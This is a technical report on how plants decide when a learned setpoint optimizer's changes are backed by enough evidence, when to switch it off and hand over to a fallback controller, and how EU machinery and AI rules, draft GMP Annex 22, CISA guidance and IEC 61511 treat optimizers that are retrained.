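A cap protects well against a single wild reading. If an analyser fault produces a reading 10σ from the target, a controller with a gain of 0.2 would move the output by 2σ, and a cap of 0.5σ would cut this to a quarter. The same cap would shorten only about one in forty ordinary corrections on the drifting column. But if the process really shifted by 10σ, the capped controller would need 15 adjustments to remove three-quarters of the shift, compared with seven for the uncapped one.

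Limiting the size of each move does not stop an optimizer from reacting to noise, because most needless moves are small. Cheng and Zafiriou's optimizer could change the temperature by at most 1 °C and the feed by at most 0.1 kg per second in each period, and the setpoints still wandered. Small moves can also add up to a large change, so a plant needs to limit each setpoint's total range as well.

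Zhang and colleagues (2001), in *Results analysis for trust constrained real-time optimization*, warn that caps on the size of each move can seriously degrade the significance test. For example, if noise gives the recommended temperature a standard deviation of 1 °C and the cap is also 1 °C, no capped recommendation can be more than one standard deviation from the present setting, so the test would block every change, however much the process had shifted. One solution is to test the uncapped recommendation and shorten the move afterwards. Zhang and colleagues instead extend the test to the value of relaxing each limit, which shows how strongly the cap restricts the optimizer.

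Ronholm and Marlin base the size of a setpoint change on how much profit it gains. After a recommendation passes the significance test, they run a second calculation to find a smaller change that captures most of the extra profit. In simulations of a reactor with noise, sudden shifts and slow decay, this greatly reduced the number of large changes, and profit either rose or fell very slightly.

An optimizer can also guarantee an improvement by keeping its step short enough. Bunin and colleagues derive the limit from the slope of the cost and the fastest rate at which that slope can change. Suppose each extra unit of boil-up lowers the cost by $4 at the present setting, and the slope changes by at most $1 for every unit moved. Any step shorter than eight units then lowers the cost. If the slope estimate could be off by $3, the true saving could be as low as $1 per unit, and the step has to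 be shorter than two units. If it could be off by $4 or more, no step is certain to help. The step limit therefore shrinks as the evidence gets weaker, so the optimizer doesn't need a separate test of whether the evidence is strong enough.

### Testing again and again

A false-change rate of 1% applies to each test. An optimizer that tests a setpoint every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day, therefore approves about one false change a day for that setpoint when the process is stable. To reduce this to one a month, the plant would have to lower the rate to about 0.035%, which raises the limit from 2.6 standard deviations to 3.6. Detecting a real change of a given size with the same reliability would then take about 67% more data.

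An optimizer is also more likely to mistake noise for a real difference if it tests repeatedly as data come in. It might try a new boil-up setting, compare it with the old one after each reading and stop as soon as the difference looks significant. In *A Tutorial on Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, Ly, Boehm and colleagues simulated 5,000 comparisons between two identical groups, running a conventional 5% significance test after each new pair of observations. By the 200th test, 43% of the comparisons had shown a significant difference at least once. With unlimited testing, the figure would reach 100%.

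Some tests stay valid no matter how often someone checks the results. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains them as betting games. The software starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the claim that the new setting makes no difference. The odds are fair, so if the claim is true, the stake does not grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. The current stake is called an e-value. The software may change the setpoint once the e-value passes the chosen level.

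Suppose the plant wants to detect a saving of half a standard deviation. Write *x* for the latest measured saving in standard deviations. After each measurement, the software multiplies its stake by

exp(0.5*x* − 0.125)

A saving of one standard deviation raises the stake by 45%, and a loss of the same size cuts it by 46%. If the saving is real, the stake reaches 100 after about 39 measurements on average. For an 80% chance of detecting the saving, the plant should allow for 55 measurements, compared with 40 for a conventional test that checks the data once. Grünwald, Koolen and Ziegel acknowledge in *E-values* that tests like the plant's may need more data than a test with a fixed sample size. They can also need less, because a strong effect ends the test early. In two real examples, Ly and colleagues reached reliable conclusions with 58% and 70% fewer data points than planned.

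The arithmetic assumes that the measurements are independent. On a drifting column, the drift could cause a run of low energy readings, and the stake would grow even if the new setting saved no energy. Switching between the old and new settings in random order reduces this risk.

An e-value is less suitable for endless monitoring, because readings from before a change weaken the evidence for it. With the same bet and five-minute readings, one uneventful day typically shrinks the stake so much that it takes another day to recover after a real change. *E-detectors* (2022) solves this by starting a new bet at every reading. The software then tracks the sum of all the stakes or, in a version that resembles a cumulative-sum chart, the largest stake. If the software raises an alarm when the sum reaches 8,640, the number of five-minute readings in 30 days, a stable process will trigger a false alarm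 no more than once a month on average.

This is a weaker guarantee than a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. A plant can have the stronger guarantee, but the paper shows that the longer the process runs before it changes, the slower the detection. For an optimizer that runs for years, limiting false alarms to a tolerable rate is more practical.

### Replacing the whole policy

A learned optimizer may also propose a new rule for choosing setpoints, which needs stronger evidence than a single setpoint change because a bad rule affects every later decision. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) describes a learning method that returns a new policy only if it can show, with a stated confidence, that the policy performs at least as well as a chosen minimum. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the old policy stays in place.

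The method uses a fifth of the recorded runs to find one promising policy and keeps the rest for a single test of that policy. Testing on separate runs prevents the exaggeration that comes from picking the best of several noisy results. The test calculates a lower confidence limit, which the true performance exceeds with, for example, 95% confidence. If a policy appears to save 1.5% of the energy with a standard error of 1%, its lower limit is about −0.1%, so the plant keeps the old policy. With four times as much data and the same average saving, the lower limit would be about 0.7%, and the plant could adopt the new policy.

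The method estimates how a new policy would have performed by giving more weight to recorded runs in which the old policy happened to act as the new one would. This works only if the old policy sometimes chose its actions at random. An ordinary plant controller always responds to the same readings in the same way, so its records contain no examples of the alternatives. The estimate for a different policy would be too low, and the method would reject almost every new policy.

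Long runs are a problem even with random choices. Suppose the old policy picks one of two boil-up settings at random every 15 minutes, and the new one picks the first setting 60% of the time. Over a day of 96 choices, the typical weight is about 0.14, but the largest possible is about 40 million, so the estimate would depend heavily on a few unusual days.

On a standard simulated task of driving a car up a hill, the strictest version of the method needed 900 runs to find an improvement, or 400 with a more careful search. A less strict version needed as few as 50. Fewer than 0.6% of the approved policies performed worse than the minimum, compared with the permitted 5%. Thomas and colleagues also tested the method on a small grid puzzle and on advertising data, but not in a plant. They warn that the guarantee is only approximate if the environment changes over time, as it does in a drifting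 process.

The guarantee also covers only one update. The original paper stated that the chance of approving at least one bad policy over many updates was at most twice the permitted error. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this limit to the permitted error times the number of updates. For an optimizer that updates weekly with a permitted error of 5% per update, the limit is 65% after 13 weeks and 100% after 20, though the true chance may be lower. A plant that wants to keep the chance to 5% over a year of weekly updates could permit an error of about 0.1% per update, but each update would then need more data.

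An optimizer can adopt a new policy in some situations and keep the old one in others. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that finds several policies that perform almost equally well and compares their decisions. Where the policies disagree, the evidence is weak, so the method keeps the existing rule. It then adopts the combined policy only if the lower confidence limit on the improvement is above zero. In more than 2,000 simulated trials, it wrongly approved a policy at most 5% of the time. With at least 1,000 records, it found improvements more often than the 2015 method, but with 500 or fewer, a simpler approach did better. The method handles only choices between two options, so it could be used to decide whether to switch to a new boil-up setting but not how far to move the setting.

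A plant that buys a finished optimizer cannot retrain its policy. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that methods like that of Thomas and colleagues can certify the policies they produce but cannot regulate one that somebody else trained. The paper's own method can regulate such a policy, but it limits the average loss rather than giving high confidence in each policy, so the average across many plants can be acceptable even if a few of them do badly.

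### The cost of waiting

All these rules delay some useful changes. Yip and Marlin measured the effect in *Results Analysis in a Constrained Real-Time Optimization (RTO) System* (2003), using a simulated reactor over 100 optimizer runs. Midway through, one reaction suddenly sped up by half. Their test draws confidence regions around the old and new recommendations and enlarges both until they touch. The plant adopts the new setpoints if the regions touch only above a chosen confidence level. The last column of the table is calculated for two equally noisy recommendations, neither of them at a limit.

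| Confidence level required | Total profit | Pure-noise changes that pass |
|---|---|---|
| No test | $106,570 | 100% |
| 50% | $106,670 | 25% |
| 70% | $106,370 | 9% |

The most profitable of these tests was very lenient, and the stricter one produced less profit than using no test. The differences are only 0.1% to 0.2% of profit and come from one simulated series, so they may be partly luck. The simulation probably left out the profit lost to the upset that each change causes, since the optimizer used steady-state models. Even so, the 1% significance level that statisticians often use by default may be too strict when changes cost little.

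How much evidence an optimizer needs also depends on how often the process really changes. Suppose it reviews the boil-up once a day. Usually the best setting has not changed, but sometimes it has jumped up by 3.4 standard deviations of the noise in the recommendation. Ignoring such a jump wastes $480 by the next review, and the loss grows with the square of the error. The table gives the smallest recommended increase, in standard deviations, that is worth adopting in full.

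| Cost of making the change | Jumps on 1 day in 100 | Jumps on 1 day in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| $50 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| $200 | 3.3 | 2.5 |

Making a recommended increase of 2.5 standard deviations would lose about $170 on average, before the cost of the change, if real jumps are rare, but gain about $180 if they are common. The frequency of real jumps matters more here than the cost of changing the setpoint, because a change made in response to noise leaves the plant at the wrong setpoint for a day. Weaker evidence could be enough if the plant can reverse a mistake within an hour, but the optimizer should need stronger evidence if a mistake might ruin a batch.

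A strict significance test is most harmful when the optimizer's model is wrong. Ronholm and Marlin simulated a reactor with three reactions but gave the optimizer a model with only two. The test left the plant "stuck" at a poor operating point, and removing it greatly increased profit. They recommend loosening or removing the test in such cases.

A plant can avoid some of this loss by letting evidence build up from one review to the next. If the optimizer recommends an increase of 1.5 standard deviations, a test with a limit of 2.6 blocks it, and will block the same recommendation again at the next review. But if six independent recommendations average 1.5 standard deviations above the present setting, that average is about 3.7 of its own standard deviations above the setting, so a test on the average would approve the change.

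## When should the optimizer be switched off, and what takes over?

A plant should switch an optimizer off when the process would probably run better or more safely without it. The plant needs rules for stopping the whole optimizer as well as checks on individual setpoint changes, because an optimizer can overreact through a series of small changes that each pass the checks. It also needs a simpler controller ready to take over.

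### What should trigger a stop?

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Output variance above baseline | Strong over-adjustment, an unstable loop | Small increases, faults that the optimizer is masking |
| Inputs moving more while the output gets no steadier | Noise-chasing, even if the product stays in specification | Needless moves hidden among those that real drift requires |
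| Inputs stuck at their limits | A fault too large to cancel, a valve that no longer responds | Noise-chasing in the middle of the range |
| Conditions outside the training data | New feeds, production rates or weather | Familiar conditions in which an input's effect has changed |
| Sensor faults | Missing, frozen or impossible readings | Slow loss of calibration |
| Operator judgment | Problems that no sensor measures | Changes too small to see in the scatter |

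Some of these triggers catch faults that others miss. If the methanol analyser freezes at 0.71%, the variance drops to zero and the column looks steady. A check for repeated values would find the fault within half an hour. With the column's usual noise and readings to two decimal places, six identical readings in a row would occur by chance only about once in seven years.

Sensor faults are common. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials in two large buildings where sensors froze, jumped or gave impossible values. Automatic checks found many of these faults, but staff noticed others only by watching closely or after the system had dropped out of AI control. One chiller's sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the main pipe, and the software learned to allow for the difference. If a technician had then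 recalibrated the chiller's sensor, the learned correction would have caused a 2 °F error. A plant should therefore pause or recheck an optimizer after maintenance as well as after faults.

The most profitable setting is often at a limit, so an input at its limit is an ambiguous sign that the optimizer should be switched off. It is a better trigger for switching off if engineers list in advance the limits at which they expect the optimizer to run.

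An optimizer can also stay inside every limit and still do worse than the controller it replaced. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-day test on the heating network of a research factory in Germany. In production mode, if the temperature in the middle of the buffer tank left the range from 45 °C to 85 °C, the conventional rules took over until it recovered. The learned controller ran stably, but its supply temperature fell short of the target by 3.5 °C, compared with 1.1 °C under the rules. Its energy also cost slightly more (8.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 8.3), although it had been cheaper in simulation.

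The temperature limits were much too wide to catch a shortfall of this size. The controller also kept switching the heat store between charging and discharging without taking advantage of price changes. A trigger based on input movement might have caught this, but Lademann and colleagues think the switching helped steady the network. The test is weak evidence that the rules were better, because it was short and the two controllers started from different conditions. Still, it gives plants good reason to compare the optimizer's results with those of its fallback, as well as checking for danger.

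### A limit on the variance

One simple rule is to stop the optimizer when the variance of 100 readings, *s*², exceeds 1.5 times the baseline variance, σ². If the readings are independent and normally distributed, 99*s*²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with 99 degrees of freedom. The rule stops the optimizer when this quantity exceeds 148.5. The table shows how often that happens.

| Correction gain λ on a stable process | True variance | Chance of a stop in one window of 100 readings |
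|---|---|---|
| 0 (no adjustment) | σ² | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 1.11σ² | 1% |
| 0.5 | 1.33σ² | 19% |
| 1 | 2σ² | 97% |

Full correction makes successive readings correlated, which lowers the last figure to about 93%. On the column, 100 readings take a little over eight hours, so checking the variance in separate 100-reading windows would cause about one false stop a year. Recalculating it after every reading would detect a change sooner but cause false stops roughly seven times as often.

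Engineers need far more data to estimate the baseline than to run the test. If they use only 100 readings for the baseline, the chance of a false stop rises from 0.1% to about 2% per window. With 1,000 readings, it is about 0.2%. Persistent disturbances raise the chance further. If the correlation between successive readings is 0.9 and fades steadily as the readings get further apart, the rule would stop a healthy process in roughly one window in 20, so the plant would have to space the readings out or use a longer window.

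The plant should measure the baseline while the fallback controller is running under similar conditions, and should not update it with readings taken while the optimizer is running. If the variance grew by 10% a month and the software reset the baseline every month, the rule would hardly ever stop the optimizer, even though the variance would triple in a year.

A slower test has to run alongside the fast one because an optimizer that raises the variance by 11% could pass the fast test for weeks. Suppose the slower test uses 3,000 readings, which take just over ten days to collect, and a limit of 1.08 times the baseline. It gives a false alarm in about one window in 800 and catches an 11% increase about 85% of the time. The fast test is still needed because it detects large increases sooner. If the variance doubled, a continuously updated window of 100 readings would typically reach its limit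 after about four hours, and one of 3,000 readings after about 20 hours.

The slower alarm should lead to an investigation instead of an automatic stop. An 8% increase could easily come from a change of season or feed, and an on-off trial can show whether the optimizer is responsible. Since an 11% increase in variance widens the scatter by only about 5%, most plants can wait for the answer. If engineers want to check the evidence every day, they should use an always-valid test.

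### What takes over?

The Simplex architecture is the usual design for switching between a capable controller and a trustworthy one. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple controller that can keep the system safe, and a monitor that chooses between them. Engineers originally used Simplex to test new controllers on safety-critical systems. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends it for learned controllers because testing before installation cannot cover every situation.

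A standard Simplex monitor would not stop an optimizer from reacting to noise. It switches the optimizer off only when the system nears the edge of its safe range, and over-adjustment may never take it that far. A plant can add the variance tests to the monitor so that the same switch guards against both unsafe operation and over-adjustment.

The switch also has to happen early enough, because the backup controller can recover only from certain states. This is the central point of *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026), which is about mobile robots, but it applies to factories too. Suppose the pressure in a reactor is rising by 20 kilopascals a minute towards a shutdown limit of 3,000, and the backup controller needs five minutes to stop the rise. The monitor has to switch before the pressure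 reaches 2,900.

The fallback controller can fail too. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out that a physical fault can change how a system behaves, so the original backup controller no longer suits it. If the reflux valve on the column is stuck, switching from the optimizer to a PID controller will not free it. The fallback plan therefore needs a further step, such as manual operation or a controlled shutdown.

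The safety shutdown system should be independent of the optimizer, the monitor and the fallback controller. It needs its own sensors, because one frozen sensor could give false readings to all three. A second copy of the same software would add little protection. *GURU* (2026) cites experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where the main worry is a software fault shared by every identical copy. The established defence is to use systems of different design.

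### Handing over without a jump

A poor handover can disturb the process more than the optimizer did. Suppose the optimizer controls the boil-up directly and has gradually raised it from 100 units to 104. A PID controller that last ran at 100 would cut the boil-up by four units as soon as it took over. To prevent this, the PID controller should run in the background, with its accumulated-error term continually reset so that its output matches the actual boil-up. When it takes over, it then starts at 104. *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (2024) also runs its two controllers in parallel, because starting the backup only when it is needed could cause a dangerous delay.

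If the optimizer sends only setpoints, the PID loops keep running after it stops, and operators only need to choose new setpoints. As in an on-off trial, an average of recent setpoints is usually better than the last ones it sent. Returning to the original setpoints is risky if the optimizer has been masking a fault. In the earlier example, a fault raised the water content of the methanol by 0.10 percentage points, and the optimizer cancelled most of the increase. If the target average was 0.90%, restoring the old reflux would raise the average to 1.00%, and half the readings would exceed the limit. Operators should compare the present inputs with their usual values before choosing.

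Even a gradual handover can cause a disturbance. In *High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model for Reinforcement Learning-based Control*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) let a learned controller take over from a PID system on an experimental fusion device in China. In one experiment, the learned controller was in control for 400 milliseconds, with a 30-millisecond transition at each end, and a limiter kept the voltage commands from changing too fast. The plasma current still fluctuated briefly at the handover, but the learned controller soon corrected it.

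### When stopping is risky

Batch processes can be hard to stop safely. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* simulates a reactor that turns monomer into polymer in three phases, each with its own temperature setpoint and controller gains. Freezing every input mid-batch could leave the feed running. Even after the feed is closed, the monomer already inside keeps reacting and giving off heat, so the cooling has to continue. The reactor therefore has a limit on its adiabatic temperature, the temperature the contents would reach if the remaining monomer reacted without cooling.

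Such a reactor can fall back on a fixed recipe that engineers have checked can take over in each phase. In the simulations, batches took more than an hour longer with a fixed recipe than with the learned ones. The plant can usually wait until the batch ends to switch if the only problem is extra variance, but it has to act immediately if the temperature is approaching a safety limit.

Manual fallback depends on operators who still know how to run the process. At ENEOS Materials, the learned controller has done the operators' old job for more than four years. Operators in that position may have little recent practice, and newer staff may have none. Regular planned periods without the optimizer would keep staff in practice. They could also supply fresh baseline readings and serve as the off periods in a trial of the optimizer.

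According to Herrmann's *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026), people also hesitate to press a stop button when restarting is slow or expensive, and tend to let the process run or find a workaround. A pause that keeps the optimizer calculating in the background makes it easier to stop in time.

### Google's cooling controller

In 2018, Google published an early and unusually detailed list of safeguards for a learned optimizer. Its software had recommended cooling settings to data-centre operators since 2016, but the operators found the recommendations took too much effort to carry out. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the next version, which controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes, software in the cloud read thousands of sensors, predicted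 the effects of possible actions and discarded actions whose effects it couldn't predict confidently. It checked the rest against limits chosen by the operators, and the data centre's own control system then checked the selected actions again.

If the AI broke a safety limit, Google's system automatically and smoothly switched to a neutral state. Operators could also switch from AI control back to conventional rules at any time. Google confined the AI to a narrower operating range than it could have used, which gave up some energy savings.

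The reported improvement in cooling efficiency rose from 12% to about 30% in nine months. Google measured it against performance before the AI took control, so other changes at the data centres could have contributed. Gamble and Gao do not report how often the system fell back to the rules or whether temperatures became steadier. Their list of safeguards is a good model for a design, but it is not evidence of how well each one works.

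In later trials, Luo and colleagues at DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane alternated daily between the AI and Trane's rules to run the cooling at two sites, for three months each. They discarded data from the first two hours after each handover. Cooling used about 9% less energy under the AI at one site and 13% less at the other, and the AI met its operating limits about as often as the rules did. Control went back to the rules if the AI broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or could not find an action that satisfied all its limits. Staff from either side could also switch it off if they disliked its recommendations.

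Public evidence has grown slowly since then. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts these trials as two field experiments rather than a lasting, widespread deployment. For data centres, *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that evidence from deployments has not kept up with the algorithms. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings are often not comparable and may be a poor guide to what another site could achieve. It also notes that the industry still cites Google's 2016 figure of up to 40%.

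### Should the optimizer keep learning?

A frozen policy is the easiest to supervise because the rule that is running is the one engineers tested. If performance gets worse, something else must have changed. But plants do change over time. Luo and colleagues describe chillers that slowly lost efficiency as deposits built up, then recovered at once when cleaned. A frozen policy would keep acting as if their efficiency had stayed the same.

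An adaptive fallback controller can handle some of these changes. *Improved Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Control of Time-Varying Systems* (2025) proposes one for the 22 focusing magnets of a particle accelerator. The learned policy stays frozen during operation so that it cannot drift, and the adaptive controller takes over immediately if the beam becomes nearly as wide as the opening it passes through.

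An optimizer that keeps learning in service responds fastest to change but is much harder to judge. In the cooling trials, the software retrained its model every day and took an exploratory action about 5% of the time, or roughly 14 times a day, to gather informative data. On the methanol column, one day gives 288 readings. With a false-stop rate of one window in a thousand, a test on those readings can reliably detect only a variance increase of about 38% or more. The slower test needs ten days, by which time a model retrained daily would have changed ten times. An alarm would then cover several versions of the model, some of which might have been fine.

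Scheduled retraining with review is a better compromise for most plants. Engineers can run each version long enough to test it, and keep the previous one in case they need to restore it. The review should cover how the model responds to its inputs as well as how accurately it predicts. Luo and colleagues found that an early model predicted energy use well, even though its predictions barely depended on the settings it was supposed to choose. They wrote tests based on known relationships, such as the extra energy used by running too many chillers at low load, and relied mainly on the combined score to decide whether to install a new model.

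Letting an optimizer keep learning while it runs a process makes most sense when the process changes faster than engineers can review new versions of the policy, and when mistakes do little harm and can be reversed quickly. Even then, the plant should limit how far the policy can move from the last reviewed version.

### Who should authorize a restart?

Any operator on shift should be able to stop the optimizer without asking permission. After a suspected fault, the engineer responsible for the process and the operator who will supervise the optimizer should both agree before it is restarted. The vendor can explain what went wrong but should not decide alone, since it has an interest in keeping the product running. In the trials by Luo and colleagues, the AI could not resume after a manual stop until Trane flipped a switch.

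Automatic restarts are reasonable when the cause was brief and is clearly over, such as a lost network connection. They also prevent people from forgetting to switch a system back on, which Herrmann says sometimes happens when lorry drivers turn off an unwanted braking assistant. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) allows a return to the high-performance controller once the system is safe and stable. That condition is too weak when variance triggered the stop. If the optimizer was causing the variation, switching it off will stabilize the process, and an automatic restart would bring the variation back.

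A calm period after the optimizer is switched off does not prove that the optimizer was at fault. If the high variance that triggered the stop was due to chance, the next window will usually look calmer anyway. If the variance stays high under the fallback controller, the cause is probably elsewhere in the plant.

Before the optimizer is restarted, engineers should therefore explain why it was stopped and test the repaired version. *LC-Opt* (2025), which presents a simulator for data-centre cooling, proposes a sequence that a factory could copy. The controller first runs in shadow mode, where the software records its decisions without carrying them out. It then controls a small, non-critical part of the system under supervision. Shadow mode can reveal an optimizer that responds to every stray reading, but a short on-off trial is needed to show how the process reacts to those moves.

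Engineers should also count the stops. If false stops occur about once a year, the chance of two in a given month is about one in 300. After a second stop within a month, the plant should therefore retune or retrain the optimizer before restarting it.

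## What do laws and standards require of optimizers that keep changing?

Suppose a vendor retrains an optimizer every week. Its setpoints always stay within the approved limits, but a new version raises the variance of the product by a third, the same increase that comes from correcting half of every error on a stable process. As of December 2026, few official texts would require anyone to notice this change. The European Union's laws on machinery and AI, like the main process-safety standards, mostly deal with injuries and dangerous failures. The clearest exception is a draft text for medicine factories.

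### Machinery with "self-evolving behaviour"

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), is due to replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It covers powered assemblies of linked parts, at least one of which moves, such as a packaging line. The methanol column is a fixed vessel, so the regulation would cover its pumps but probably not the column.

The strictest rules on machine learning apply to components that perform a safety function. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* requires an independent body to assess any such component that has "self-evolving behaviour". An optimizer that changes setpoints only to save energy or raise output has no safety function, so it does not need this assessment.

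Other rules apply to every control system on a machine, including an optimizer. The software must not change its own settings or rules, even while learning, if the change could create a hazard. A self-evolving control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. These rules do not require a fallback controller.

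The Machinery Regulation does not define "self-evolving". Software that retrains itself on the machine seems to qualify, but a policy that engineers freeze before sale is harder to classify.

Weekly retraining would not normally count as a "substantial modification", a change that gives whoever makes it the legal duties of a manufacturer. The definition excludes changes that the manufacturer planned and changes that do not increase a risk enough to require new protective measures. The manufacturer must still consider how the software could evolve when it assesses the risks before sale.

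The machine must record changes to its installed software, so it should record each weekly update if the optimizer runs on the machine. The longer-term logs cover only versions of safety software, kept for five years, and data on safety-related decisions, kept for one year. An engineer could therefore find out when the optimizer changed, but might have no record of the setpoints it chose.

### The AI Act and performance optimization

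The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act on 27 July 2026, postponed its main obligations for high-risk systems. Rules for a list of high-risk uses, including safety components in the supply of gas, water and electricity, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Rules for AI in regulated products moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

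The amendment also clarified that AI is not a safety component if companies use it solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimization, automation or quality control. But any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component, whatever its purpose.

An optimizer that can at worst produce impure methanol therefore falls outside the definition, but one that could overheat a reactor might fall within it. The plant could argue that its independent shutdown system removes the danger, but the amendment does not settle whether such protection counts.

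The amendment removed most of the AI Act's direct requirements for machinery and instead requires the European Commission to add equivalent ones to the Machinery Regulation. These must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the Act's rules on human oversight, logging and monitoring after sale. They will cover only high-risk AI, so they would still not apply to an ordinary setpoint optimizer.

The AI Act lets providers retrain even high-risk systems without a new conformity assessment if the change was planned. Under Article 43, a change is not a substantial modification if the provider defined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Article 15 also requires developers of systems that keep learning to reduce the risk that the systems' biased outputs will distort their later training data. An optimizer can pick up a similar bias from the records of a controlled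 plant.

Retraining could matter more for older systems. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. The European Union's amendment does not specify whether new weights in an unchanged network would count as a significant design change.

### Medicine factories

*Annex 22* is a draft on AI in good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules for making medicines. PIC/S, an international group of medicines inspectorates, put it out for consultation in July 2025. The draft covers trained models that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. An optimizer that changes only a dryer's temperature would probably be covered if the temperature affects the drug.

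Under the draft, companies should not use models in these critical applications if the models learn continuously and automatically or may give different outputs for identical inputs. The second condition excludes language models.

Weekly retraining is a borderline case. Software that retrains itself and installs the result automatically would be hard to call static, but the rules on change control seem to allow weekly retraining if engineers freeze and approve each version. The company would have to document every change, decide whether to retest the model, and fully justify any decision not to.

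A model's acceptance criteria must also be at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces, so the company has to know how well the old process performed. After installation, the company should regularly monitor the model's performance and check whether its inputs still fall within the intended range. The draft does not require a fallback controller, and it discusses human oversight mainly for models that advise an operator.

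These rules suit an inspection model better than an optimizer. A company can use stored pictures to test whether an inspection model rejects damaged tablets. But it cannot fully determine from stored readings how an optimizer's new control policy would affect the variance, because the old policy's adjustments influenced those readings. The company would have to run the new policy on the process or on a good simulator.

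The final text of Annex 22 could be less strict. The European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026) said that the consultation drew about 1,300 comments and that it expected to publish the final version by the end of 2026. GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations* reports that many respondents wanted rules based on risk instead of bans on particular technologies. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* adds that EMA was reassessing the exclusion of adaptive models and planned a workshop for 30 June and 1 July. *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (2026), published in the newsletter Pharmaceutical Online, still called the annex a draft on 17 November.

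### Government guidance on industrial AI

The guidance that CISA and its partners published in December 2025 applies to machine learning in industrial control generally, including setpoint optimizers, but it is voluntary.

The guidance recommends that plants log the inputs and outputs of AI components and limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. It also recommends that plants be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation, and that they set thresholds for doing so based on performance as well as safety. A variance limit like the one described earlier would be one such threshold, but the guidance does not specify which performance measures to use.

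For AI that only gives advice, CISA and its partners suggest putting the recommendations through the plant's existing change-management process. They present retraining mostly as good maintenance, advising plants to keep refining models with new data and to validate them in simulation before deployment. They do not call for treating each new version as a plant modification. They also warn that current international AI standards mostly suit office IT rather than industrial equipment.

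### Process-safety standards

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to the process industries. Neither is a law, though regulators often treat both as good practice. They mainly cover the safety shutdown system. An optimizer that only changes setpoints belongs to the ordinary control system, so most of the standards' requirements do not apply to it.

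Under IEC 61511, a plant must analyse how any change to its shutdown system would affect safety, and authorize the change, before making it. If the optimizer can alter a shutdown limit or bypass a safety function, each retraining would therefore need a review. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 discourages using AI to correct faults in safety software at the three highest of its four safety levels.

IEC 61511 affects ordinary control indirectly. Engineers designing a shutdown system estimate how often it will have to act, and the plant must later compare that estimate with how often it actually has to act. The 2016 edition also bars engineers from assuming that an ordinary control system will fail dangerously less than once per 100,000 hours, or about once in 11 years.

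### Who would have to notice the extra variation?

The table applies each text to the optimizer whose new version raises the variance by a third.

| Text | Would anyone have to notice? |
|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | No, although the machine should record that its software changed |
| AI Act | No, unless the optimizer's failure could endanger people |
| Draft Annex 22 | Yes, if the optimizer is critical and the company's performance measures include variation |
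| CISA guidance | No, but a plant that followed it might notice |
| IEC 61511 | Only if the shutdown system has to act more often |

Medicine manufacturers might notice problems even without Annex 22, because existing EU rules require them to review the consistency of each product's manufacturing process, normally once a year. A model retrained weekly would go through about 52 versions between annual reviews.

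Whether IEC 61511 helps depends on how close the process runs to a shutdown limit. In the earlier example, with the limit five standard deviations from the average, raising the variance by a third would increase crossings from about once in 33 years to about once in 15 months, and the plant would have to explain the difference from its original estimate. If the limit is eight standard deviations away, crossings would remain so rare that the plant would have nothing to explain. (These figures assume independent, normally distributed readings.)

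### Is each retraining a plant modification?

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration requires plants with large amounts of hazardous chemicals to have a written procedure for managing changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures. The requirement excludes "replacements in kind", which meet the original design specification. Before making a change, the plant must consider its technical basis and its effect on safety and health. The rule dates from 1992 and does not mention retraining models, so plants have to decide whether a new version of a model is a change in technology or a replacement in kind.

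The best argument for treating a new version of the optimizer as a change is that limits on setpoints do not limit how strongly the optimizer reacts. The new version could have twice the correction gain of the old one and still stay inside every limit. HSE also found that changes after commissioning were the primary cause of 20% of the control-system incidents it analysed. If the plant records each version, engineers can match a rise in variance to the update that caused it.

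A full review of every weekly update would take a lot of engineers' time, and people who sign the same form every week may stop reading it. A slow review also leaves the plant with an outdated model while equipment ages. Reviewers could not judge a neural network by reading its weights, so they would learn more from testing it than from reading a form.

It is also unclear which changes count as modifications. A moving-average controller updates its estimate of the disturbance after every run, and calling each update a modification would be absurd. A workable rule is to count a change as a modification if it makes the software respond differently to the same history of readings. The controller's updates do not, because its weight λ is fixed, but retraining a policy usually does.

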